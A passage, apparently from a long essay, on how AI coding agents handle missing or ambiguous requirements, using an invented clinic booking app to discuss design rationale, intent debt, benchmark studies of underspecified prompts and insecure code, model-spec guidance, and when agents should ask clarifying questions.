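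Decision records written in plain sentences avoid the arguments about notation. One person still has to spend time writing them so that somebody else can benefit later, which may be why so few people do it. *Design rationale* (2008), an article on the state of the field, found that after more than 30 years of research it was still uncertain whether the records were worth the effort of collecting them. Many of the research projects, perhaps most, had received little or no empirical testing.

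### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, has adapted these older ideas to projects in which AI writes much of the code. She starts from technical debt, which refers to shortcuts in code that make a system harder to change later. She adds two kinds of debt that can grow even while the code is in good order.

Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of how its system works. Storey cites Naur, who described something close to it. A developer who writes code by hand has to form at least a partial picture of the system, but one who accepts an agent's code may not. One sign of cognitive debt is that changes have results the team did not expect.

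Intent debt is the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons that should guide changes to a system. The missing note about the insurer is an example. Intent debt is found in documents, tests and specifications, unlike cognitive debt, which is a gap in people's understanding.

Storey illustrates the difference with a student team from an entrepreneurship course. The students built their product quickly, but by the eighth week simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and progress had stalled. They blamed messy code. When she questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written the reasons down. The case shows what the two debts can look like, but not how much each contributed to the trouble, since the code may also have been messy and there was no similar team with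 good notes to compare.

Each debt makes the other worse. A newcomer to a project with no written purpose will struggle to form an accurate picture of it, and a team that doesn't understand its system can't write good reasons for it. Storey also thinks the debts differ in how easily people can repair them. A team can clean up code later, and it can rebuild some understanding by walking through the system together or having an agent reimplement a feature in a different way. Intent may be difficult or impossible to recover, so she recommends writing it down when the decision is made.

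Storey's framework assumes a team that once understood its system, or could have. The clinic's owner never understood the code, so she has cognitive debt from the first day. She may be able to live with it, as long as an agent or a hired developer can work out how the app functions when she needs a change. Storey notes the argument that managers have always had to trust teams whose work they don't follow in detail. The owner can't hand over the intent in the same way, because she may be the only person who knows about the insurer's rule or the crowded waiting room.

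### Chat logs, plans and later explanations

A project built with an agent leaves behind more text than most older projects did, and some of it might serve as a decision record.

A saved chat log was written as the decisions were made. If the owner typed that the insurer forbids visits of more than 15 minutes, the log contains the reason in her own words. If the log is complete and nobody mentioned a limit before the agent wrote one, the limit was probably the agent's default. But logs are often incomplete. The owner may have settled the matter on the phone, or in another chat that she later deleted.

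Parnas and Clements complained about documents written as a "stream of consciousness", with each fact placed where it occurred to the author. Readers couldn't find what they needed, tell what was missing, or locate every passage that a change had made false. A chat log has the same form. Agents can search a long log in moments, which solves much of the first problem. It is harder to establish which statements still hold. The owner may have asked for 15 minutes, then 20, then 15 again for some patients, and a developer may have changed the code by hand since.

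Somebody therefore has to turn the log into an up-to-date account. *Summarising the evolution of design concepts within a design rationale framework* (1993) describes a similar effort to filter, combine and index the discussions of a three-year project into one document of reasons. An agent could now draft such a document with little effort, ideally while the owner can still correct it.

Some agents write a plan before they start coding. A plan is shorter and better organised than a log, and Storey counts implementation plans among the written materials that can preserve intent. But designers learn things while building that overturn earlier decisions, and if the agent departs from the plan without updating it, the plan will mislead the next reader. A plan may also contain no reasons. A line reading "Maximum appointment: 15 minutes", for example, only repeats what is in the code. After a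 one-sentence prompt, a plan is probably most useful before coding starts, because an owner who reads it then can object to the agent's assumptions.

An explanation that an agent generates later, from the code alone, is the weakest of these substitutes. Suppose the legal rule, the preference and the accident would all have led to the same code. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each history once a reader has seen the code:

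P(history | code) ∝ P(code | history) × P(history)

If P(code | history) is the same for all three histories, reading the code does not change the odds between them, however capable the reader is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of such limits in booking apps are accidents, 15% are preferences and 5% are legal rules. An agent that always answers "accident" would be right four times out of five, but wrong every time the limit is a legal rule.

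Real code usually contains some clues. A developer might have named the limit after the insurer, for example, or applied it only to insured patients. Without clues, an agent can still produce a sensible explanation, perhaps that short appointments keep the day on schedule, but it would sound right under all three histories. Storey warns that generated documentation can replace understanding with the appearance of it, which makes cognitive debt harder to detect.

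This practice differs from the one Parnas and Clements recommended. They also wanted documents that tidied up events afterwards, but their writers had made the decisions and knew which alternatives they had rejected. Those writers faked the order of events but kept the real reasons. Parnas and Clements also told writers to mark missing information as missing. An agent that documents old code could do the same: "No reason found for the 15-minute limit. Ask the owner before changing it." An agent building a new app could note beside each default that nobody had asked for it, so the next developer would know that a limit like this one was an accident.

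### Whether an agent can simply reread the code

A coding agent can read the clinic's whole codebase each time somebody wants a change, so developers can learn much of what they want to know without notes. Many of the hard questions in the Microsoft studies concerned how code behaves, such as what caused a particular state or what else depends on a function. An agent can often answer these by reading the code and running it. When it can, notes that describe what the code does are of little use, and they go out of date.

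Many reasons are also easy to infer. Nobody needs a note on why an app stores passwords in protected form. If the insurer publishes its rules, an agent with web access might even find the 15-minute limit there. But it could not search the web for a private contract, or learn that the owner tried half-hour visits last spring and gave them up.

The Microsoft developers also started with the code. LaToza and colleagues found that, of the time they spent understanding code, 42% went on reading it and another 20% on using a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. Two-thirds still had serious trouble understanding the reasons behind it. When the code didn't help, they asked a colleague in person, and they rarely wrote down the answer. An agent can likewise ask the owner, if it recognises that it should and she is still there and remembers.

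According to Storey, some practitioners go further and argue that it doesn't matter how a system came to be the way it is, because people can reconstruct whatever they need when they need it. This argument is much more convincing for a small app whose owner uses it every day than for the software of a clinic that has changed hands.

A note recording a reason is worth keeping, roughly, if p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that somebody will need the reason and have no other way to learn it, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the cost of writing the note and keeping it current. For password protection, p is almost zero. For the insurer's rule, a p of 5% and a loss of $5,000 would justify spending up to $250 on a note that takes two minutes to write. Agents lower c further by drafting notes, but only tests can establish whether agents make better changes when they have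 such notes to read.

Ko and colleagues doubted the value of recording everything, since people may never read most of it, or may read it after it is out of date. They suggested that recording design knowledge on demand might work better. That would work for the crowded waiting room as long as the same owner still runs the clinic, but not for the insurer's rule if the only person who knew about it was a receptionist who has since left.

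## Experiments that withhold requirements from the model

The clinic app example used invented figures, twenty defaults that each had a 90% chance of suiting the owner, but researchers can measure how well models fill such gaps. They take a programming task with a full set of requirements, remove some or make them vague, and run the original tests on the code the model writes from what remains. They know exactly what is missing, which is rarely possible with a real project. But they also decide what the user wanted, so a program that follows another sensible reading of the request counts as a failure.

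### The same wrong program ten times

One way to look for a missing requirement is to make the same request several times. If two versions of the clinic's app treat late cancellations differently, the owner learns that she never stated a rule about them. Several research tools detect ambiguous requests this way. Richter and Papadakis tested whether the method is reliable, using three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

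The study took its tasks from three standard collections. MBPP has 378 beginners' exercises in Python, HumanEval has 164 short functions, and LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems, of which the study used 182. The study also used rewritten versions that left out or muddled part of each task. MBPP had three such versions, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory.

For each task, the researchers requested one program at a time and ran it on a fixed set of inputs. They stopped as soon as a program's output differed from an earlier one's, because the model had produced two interpretations. If ten programs in a row agreed on every input, they counted the task as collapsed. They then checked whether the shared interpretation passed the task's own tests.

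Exercise 294 in MBPP, for example, asks for the largest value in a mixed list. Given a list containing the word "clinic", the whole number 3 and the decimal 7.5, all ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 return 7.5, so the procedure finds a single interpretation. The exercise's tests expect 3, but a person comparing the programs would see no sign of a problem. The exercise had not been reworded to make it unclear.

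Ten programs are a small sample. After k matching programs, one can be 95% confident that the model's chance of producing anything different is below ε, where

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

With k = 10 programs per task, ε is about 26%, so a model that counts as collapsed might still give another interpretation one time in five. Lowering ε to 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost more than $391 for the MBPP exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

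On the original MBPP exercises, the models were consistently wrong on 10% to 16% of tasks (another passage of the paper gives 10% to 11%). On the rewritten versions, the share rose to between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the kind of gap. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 23% with ambiguous wording, 32% with a missing requirement and 50% with contradictory requirements. The last figure deserves the least weight, because a contradictory request has no correct answer and the tests accept only one resolution.

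On LiveCodeBench, the models were consistently wrong on 18% to 32% of the original contest problems and on about as many of the rewritten ones.

Repeating a request and comparing the resulting programs reveals some gaps. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed nearly three times as often when the task had something missing. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but finding none is weak evidence that the request was clear.

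This weakness also affects tools that ask the user a question only when their programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini and had a second model, which knew the intended program, answer its questions. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original wording. On 23% of the tasks, the tool asked nothing because all its programs agreed on the same wrong interpretation. Its questions concerned only the differences between its own programs. If two versions of the clinic's app both allowed cancellation at any hour but sent different confirmation messages, such a tool would ask the owner about the messages but not about the cancellation deadline.

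In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite, that ambiguity makes programs diverge. They wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 function-sized tasks. One ambiguous request is to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while another drops every number that appears twice and returns 1, 3, 5. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of pairs of GPT-4's programs that behaved differently rose from 14% to 28% when the wording was ambiguous.

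The two results are compatible because 72% of the pairs still agreed. Average disagreement can double even if the model settles on a single interpretation for most tasks.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* also reports that ambiguity lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Without GPT-4, the average loss is about 4 points. On tasks from one source, BigCodeBench, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points for every kind of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Because GPT-4's losses were so similar across the kinds of ambiguity, they look more like a fault in its runs than an effect of wording. The six models tested date from 2023 to January 2025. When asked directly whether a request was ambiguous, most of them flagged clear requests about as often as ambiguous ones.

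Every task in these experiments is a single function, so the percentages do not carry over to a coding agent that builds an application like the clinic's. The warning about agreement probably still applies, because differences between a model's answers can reveal an ambiguity only if the model sometimes produces the other reading.

### Requirements stated more than once

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on programming prompts with one constraint deleted. The share of correct programs fell by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval, where a short comment describes the whole task, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. The drop may have been smaller on LiveCodeBench because contest problems repeat information. They typically include a full description, a list of limits, a definition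 of the input and output formats, and several worked examples.

One of the contest problems asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to k. Deleting "distinct" and "positive" removes a requirement but leaves the worked examples, one of which gives the answer 3 (1 + 2) for n = 2 and k = 6. If repeats were allowed, 1 + 1 would give a smaller sum, and if negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum. A careful reader can therefore recover both deleted words from that example.

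The clinic's owner could protect a rule in the same way. She might write that patients can cancel for free until 24 hours before a visit, and add that a patient due at nine on Tuesday who cancels at ten on Monday pays the fee. If either sentence is unclear, the other helps clarify it.

The evidence that examples cause the difference is only suggestive, since neither Richter and Papadakis nor Akli and colleagues removed the examples alone. Contest problems are also much harder, and several of the ten models solved fewer than one in six of them with the full description, so they had few correct answers to lose. GPT-5-mini, which solved the most, lost 8% of its correct answers on LiveCodeBench when a constraint was removed, close to its 10% loss on HumanEval.

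Akli and colleagues also found cases where deleting a requirement made the code correct. In one, the program must find the shortest trip that visits every city in a network of roads. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the length of the longest route through the network. In the sample case, the roads total 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11. With the full description, the model subtracted the longest single road, which is 4, and answered 14. After the researchers deleted the line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model used the correct method.

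They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, had triggered a memorised solution to a different problem. On average, deleting a constraint from a contest problem corrected 29 programs per model and broke 39. Making the wording vaguer without deleting anything corrected 41 and broke 43.

A simpler possible explanation for these near-balances is that almost any change to a prompt will turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Akli and colleagues argue that the improvements are not just chance, because vaguer wording helped at least two models on each of 69 problems. But the ten models made 411 improvements in total, and scattering that many at random over 1,055 problems would put two or more on about 62 of them. So the road example shows that a detail can mislead a model, but the totals give little reason to write vague prompts on purpose.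 The deleted details were also mostly numerical limits and format rules, which often don't affect the method, unlike a requirement such as the clinic's cancellation deadline, which a model can't infer from the rest of the prompt.

### Whole projects with a user who answers questions

An application can have hundreds of requirements, whereas a function may have only five. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReqClarifyBench, a benchmark of 341 projects: 140 games, 100 small apps and 101 websites. The prompts average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of the clinic prompt. Each prompt has a hidden document that lists an average of 193 separate requirements.

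The projects come from three existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had a model collect the requirements scattered through each project's materials, such as its description, scoring guide, reference code and tests. They then had a model reduce each document to its central idea, which became the prompt. Two of the researchers checked the results.

The model under test could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before writing its own requirements document. GPT-5.6-Sol played the user and answered from the hidden document. It played three characters based on logs of real developers: an expert who answers precisely, a vague user who leaves out details, and a user who changes their mind. Two people who read 180 of the conversations without labels identified the character about 96% of the time. This shows the characters were distinct, but not that real users would give the same answers.

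A third model scored the finished documents against the hidden ones. Each requirement earned 1 point if it was covered, 0 if it was missing and −1 if it was contradicted. The six models tested averaged 0.212 without asking questions, so they correctly guessed at least a fifth of the requirements from a 13-token prompt. The average rose to 0.494 when they asked questions.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best documents, scoring 0.727, though only a fifth of its questions brought out a requirement. A third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions did, but its documents scored only 0.357. Asking good questions and turning the answers into an accurate document seem to be different skills. The number of rounds may matter too, since GPT-5.6-Sol typically questioned vague users for 14 or 15 rounds and Gemini stopped after two or three. The type of user made a large difference to every model. Average scores were 0.61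 with the expert and about 0.44 with each of the other two.

Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol inside their usual harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Both asked more productive questions there but wrote less accurate documents. With the expert user, document scores were 15% lower in Claude Code and 24% lower in Codex.

The final experiment tested whether better documents lead to better software. Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol built the projects from the bare prompt, from a document GPT-5.6-Sol had written without asking questions, and from one it had written after questioning the user. Scores range from 0 to 1 and follow the original benchmarks' methods, which use recordings of play for the games and browser tests for the apps and websites.

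| Projects | Bare prompt | Document written without asking | Document written after asking | Gain from writing | Further gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 | 0.261 | 0.145 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 | 0.092 | 0.400 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 | 0.113 | 0.275 |

For games, writing a document accounts for 64% of the total improvement and asking questions for 36%. Writing accounts for 29% of the improvement for websites and only 19% for small apps.

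The gain from writing alone is harder to explain, because the model learned nothing new about the user. The document may have led the agent to attempt more. A 12-token request for a game may produce a bare sketch, while a long list of features leads to a fuller game that earns more points. Extra computation may also explain the gain. An agent that writes a document first uses more computation before it starts to code, and it might have done as well by using the same amount on planning or testing. The experiment had no group that did this. Asking questions also takes computation, which may account for part of the second gain, though it seems unlikely to account for all of the jump from 0.543 to 0.943.

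Another difficulty with the scoring is that the simulated user answered from documents a model had compiled partly from the benchmarks' own scoring guides and tests, so by asking questions the agent could learn what would earn points. This is partly fair, since a real owner also judges an app by wishes she could reveal if asked. But the simulated user had about 193 wishes ready in writing. The clinic's owner could not list that many, and if Brooks is right, she will discover some only by using the app. An hour of questions would probably help her less than these scores suggest.

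The scores for bare prompts may also be unfairly low, because a game that fits its short request can still lose points for differing from a design the agent never saw. The average of 0.012 for games is therefore weak evidence of how many users would be disappointed, since someone with no particular game in mind might enjoy the result.

Finally, the code scores come from a single model, GPT-5.6-Sol. It generated the questions, answers, documents and code, and it may interpret its own phrasing unusually well. The scores are also averages over the three characters, so they don't show how much a vague user gained.

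Even so, asking improved the scores for all three kinds of project. On small apps, the same agent's score rose from below 0.5 to 0.943 once it had the missing information. This suggests that missing requirements had limited its score more than any lack of coding skill.

The results also revise an earlier warning about long lists of requirements. Yang and colleagues found that older chat models' compliance could fall by 19% as a prompt grew from one requirement to 19. GPT-5.6-Sol's documents probably contained far more than 19 requirements, but they still improved the code.

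### Security requirements that nobody mentions

The simulated users knew what they wanted and only had to be asked, but an owner may not know that a security requirement exists. She would nearly always agree to it if somebody explained it, so security experiments depend less on the researchers' choice of interpretation.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 features from open-source Python projects. A programmer had once written each feature with a security hole, which was later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the feature worked and whether the old hole was back. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working features, at 57%, but only 11.8% of the features both worked and were secure.

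In one of its failures, the feature worked, but the function that checks passwords returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of doing the usual slow calculation. An attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the replies, while an owner who tested the login page would notice nothing wrong.

Those models date from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models in seven programming languages. Each of its 150 real security holes is the basis of three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security. Six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the Fable 5.2 model that did well on Vibe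 Code Bench, had the best result.

In one task, the agent had to write a service that imports uploaded YAML files. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug with corrupt files. Its service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a default setting that lets an uploaded file determine which program objects are created. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe setting, although their instructions did not mention it either.

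Success varied greatly with the kind of requirement. The agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks about memory errors, where the fix is usually a check near the affected code. The rate was 18% for tasks about access control and under 1% for tasks about exposing private information. Wu and colleagues point out that a good programmer adds a bounds check out of habit, but cannot tell from the code alone which data a reply may reveal. A programmer likewise could not tell from the code whether a receptionist may see the reason for a patient's visit.

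Both benchmarks consist entirely of places where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure, which would require measurements of live applications. They also do not show that agents are worse than people, because the original human code would score zero on every task. Some protections appeared in all 12 applications that Ong and Vikati had agents build, without being requested. The benchmarks do show that the fact that code works is poor evidence that it is secure, even when recent agents write it.

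### Unable, or not told

An agent can fail a security test because it couldn't write the protection or because it didn't realise the protection was needed. Wu and colleagues partly separated these causes by adding one sentence to every task, asking the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6-Sol, by 16 to 17 points for two other models, and by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three models with the larger gains produced working code about as often as before.

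The sentence contained no technical information, so those three models could already write many of the protections they had left out. It helped little with private information, where results stayed close to zero, since an agent can be careful without having been told which facts the clinic wants to keep from whom.

Reminders helped the older models less. Zhao and colleagues included a general security reminder in their main test, where 11.8% of features worked and were secure. Also naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised that share only to 15.1%. Having the agent first choose the likely weaknesses from a list raised it to 14.5%, but the share of features that worked at all fell from 57% to 50%. Newer models seem to make better use of a general reminder, though the comparison is rough because the two benchmarks have different tasks.

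Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave the agent specific security requirements, which a tool selected from a security manual using only the task, not the tests. On 59 short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%. On 28 larger tasks, each a small web service, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%.

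The code also gained protections that the tests did not check. Sixteen of the 28 web services written with the requirements limited users' requests or resource use, compared with none of those written without them. None of Ong and Vikati's 12 applications limited repeated failed logins, which is the sort of default that an explicit list of requirements can change.

However, the share of programs that both worked and were secure hardly improved. For the web services, it rose from 17 to 18 of 28. For the Python tasks, it rose from 12 to 18 of 59, a difference small enough to be chance. Farinha wrote the manual, built the tool, and ran each task only once per condition, so somebody else needs to repeat the experiment.

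Part of the reason is how the programs were tested to see whether they worked. Six web services passed these tests when written without the security requirements but failed when written with them, four because the new code was stricter. One of these four would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with "pass1".

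Many owners would prefer the longer password, but the clinic's owner might not if many of her patients are in their eighties and would phone the front desk whenever they were locked out. A ready-made list of security requirements also contains choices she has not examined.

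## Whether models ask, state their assumptions or guess

An agent that receives the clinic prompt can deal with the gaps in at least four ways. It can question the owner before it starts. It can pick defaults, build the app and list what it assumed. It can pick the same defaults and mention none of them. Or it can build something small, such as a calendar with invented patients, and see what she objects to.

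Asking first led to better software in ReqClarifyBench, but the simulated users there had no other demands on their time. The clinic's owner has patients waiting, so it matters how much of her time asking, stating assumptions or guessing would take, and which mistakes each would prevent.

### What each option costs the owner

In the earlier example, the agent faces twenty open choices and gets two wrong on average. If it guesses without telling the user, she spends no time on the choices at first, but she finds out about the mistakes only when a patient complains, if at all.

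If the agent asks about all twenty and each answer takes a minute, she spends 20 minutes, and about 18 of her answers only confirm what the agent would have done anyway. That is ten minutes for each mistake prevented, which is worthwhile if the mistake would have exposed medical records but not if it concerned the wording of a reminder. The delay to the project can be much longer than 20 minutes, because an agent that stops with a question while she is busy at the front desk may sit idle until the evening. Without stopping, it could have finished the whole app in under an hour.

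She could read a list of twenty assumptions in perhaps two minutes and reply only about the two wrong ones. But the app would already be built by then, so correcting an assumption about its structure, such as that the clinic will only ever have one branch, may mean rebuilding much of it. That is a small loss for a $22 app that no patient has used yet.

By trying a small working version, she can discover problems that no question would have brought to mind, such as the receptionist having no way to enter a phone booking. But it won't show her what happens when two patients want the same slot.

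As a rough rule, a question is worth asking when

a × (1 − p) × L > q

where a is the probability that she can answer it correctly, p is the probability that the default suits her anyway, L is the loss from a wrong default, and q is the cost of her time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the default cancellation deadline is wrong for her, and that a wrong one would cost her $200 in missed appointments. She certainly knows the answer, so the question is worth $80 and takes a minute. A question about who may read patients' records can be worth asking even if the default is 98% likely to be right, because the loss could be enormous. If the question is which code library should protect the passwords, a is close to zero, and asking her achieves nothing however much depends on the choice.

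The same rule works for a list of assumptions if a becomes the probability that she reads the line and notices the mistake.

The agent has to estimate p itself, which may be the hardest part. Because of semantic collapse, a model may treat a choice as settled when the prompt allowed other readings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. An early version included a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this rule among the guidelines, the weakest level of instruction. Hints in the context can override a guideline even if no one explicitly cancels it.

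The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all her files. To avoid such misunderstandings, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents are expected to fill in the details of vague instructions themselves, while taking care over real-world effects. It describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

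The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz's summary of the new text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says that a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, cover several readings of an ambiguous one if it can, and seek clarification as needed. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that earlier conversations and other context should inform the model's idea of what a person intends, and that acting with care includes following relevant professional norms.

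For the clinic, a reasonable reading is that an agent should keep patients out of one another's records without being told, because any professional would. It could cover several readings of the cancellation rule by making the deadline a setting the owner can change. It is less clear whether the agent should also interrupt her to ask about the deadline, since phrases such as "as needed" leave that decision to the model.

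Anthropic similarly says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, where the Model Spec relies on rules of action.

These documents describe what the companies aim for. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and cannot cover every situation.

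### How often an agent stops to ask

Anthropic has published some of the few figures on what agents do in ordinary use, based on about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, its questions also increased faster than people's interruptions of its work.

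When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% were to request passwords or other access. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These categories may overlap, because a choice between approaches can also be a question about requirements. For example, if the agent asks a clinic owner whether to take card payments at booking or at the desk, her answer decides how the clinic will work.

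Anthropic counted the times Claude Code stopped but not the vague requests it received, so the figures don't show how often it received a vague request and carried on without asking. They also don't show whether its questions were good. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code, may affect the results. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions.

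The reasons people interrupt agents give some idea of what agents fail to ask. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Only 5% were to change the requirements partway through. Developers often refine their requests as they go, but most refinements probably come between turns, after the person has seen a result. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

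New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, even though experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were watching for trouble. The clinic's owner is a new user with no technical context to supply, so she is less likely to step in when the agent is making a choice she would dislike, and more depends on the agent asking her questions.

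### Which questions help

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing facts hurt an agent most and which questions a user can answer. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real problem reports about open-source Python software, removing some kinds of information from each. An agent based on Seed OSS 36B, a freely available model, then tried to fix the problems. It succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

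Details of the error, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, were the best predictor of success, followed by guidance on how to carry out the fix. A description of the behaviour the user wanted, which people often leave out, was a weaker predictor. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges of the estimates overlap. It also comes from repairs, whereas the clinic's first prompt has no error to report and the agent mostly needs to know what behaviour the owner wants.

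The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could look up or copy, such as the Python version or the text of an error. Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings or required a judgement, such as which version would be best. As the number of questions grew, a smaller share were answerable and the agent's success levelled off.

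The researchers used both findings to train a small model, CLARITI, to write questions. They rewarded it for asking what a user could answer and focusing on the kinds of information that had predicted success, and for avoiding stock questions and ones the report had already answered. They tested it on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user and the same agent doing the repairs.

| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Problems fixed, out of 250 |
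|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 56 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 89 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 92 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 0 | 104 |

The agent made 48 fewer fixes when information was removed. It recovered 36 of them with CLARITI's questions and 33 with GPT-5's. That difference is too small to mean much, but CLARITI needed about two fewer questions per problem. Details of the error were the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one report, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer.

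Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering the text it works from. Their evidence is a version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerable questions. The agent succeeded 24.4% of the time with that version's questions, against 22.4% with no questions. That is still slightly better than not asking, so it suggests wasted effort more than harm. The explanation also seems incomplete, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable about as rarely (34% in both cases) but led to a success rate of 29.6%.

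Even the best questions had answers only 37% of the time. The simulated user knew exactly what was in the original report, while a real person might know more or less. A separate model wrote the questions, so the test did not measure whether an agent would notice by itself that something was missing. Ambig-SWE, a related benchmark, tests whether agents detect an incomplete request, ask targeted questions and use the answers.

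### Asking while the person is still typing

An assistant could also ask questions before the owner finishes writing her request. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works while the user is typing a description. A small model checks the text for signs of a gap or conflict and calls a larger model only when it finds enough evidence. The larger model then either asks a question or gives no response.

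The main example is an online shop. The author has listed the payment methods but not what happens if a payment fails, so the assistant asks about that. Later the author allows customers to buy without an account but also requires every order to appear in the customer's account. The assistant points out the conflict before the author writes three more paragraphs that depend on these requirements.

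The researchers tested the tool on 100 programming tasks from HiL-Bench, a benchmark whose task descriptions contain deliberate flaws called blockers. The tasks had 353 blockers in total, each of which was missing information, an ambiguity or a contradiction between requirements. Three language models played the person writing the description. When a question was about a blocker, the researchers supplied the intended answer.

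Without help, the simulated authors dealt with 16% to 31% of the blockers when they rewrote a description. This rose to 63% to 75% when the larger model asked questions after the description was finished. Adding questions during the writing raised it by another 4.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the author, to between 76% and 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking questions at all, with a smaller gain from their timing.

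The learned timing was not very accurate either. A much simpler schedule, which checked the text after every second sentence, produced questions that were nearly as good. The assistant was better at getting authors to add missing information than to fix ambiguities or contradictions.

Le and colleagues found these gains in the description but did not test whether they led to better code. A blocker counted as dealt with if the author visibly responded to it, even if the response was wrong. The simulated authors were also unusually patient, accepting at least 94% of the questions put to them during the writing. At least 60% of the questions asked after the description was finished matched no blocker on the list. Some of these may have been sensible, but a person would have had to read them all.

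The owner's sentence would give such an assistant very little to work with. It ends before the first check is due, whereas the descriptions in the test ran to almost 800 tokens. The method suits people who already write a page of requirements, but someone who submits a single line needs to be asked questions afterwards.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) reports a smaller test with human participants. Computing students compared answers from a coding assistant trained to ask about unclear requests with answers from an ordinary assistant. They preferred the trained assistant's answers for precision and focus in 82% of cases. However, the students were judging requests that a model had invented. They had no software of their own at stake and had not spent hours answering questions about it.

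### An owner who cannot answer

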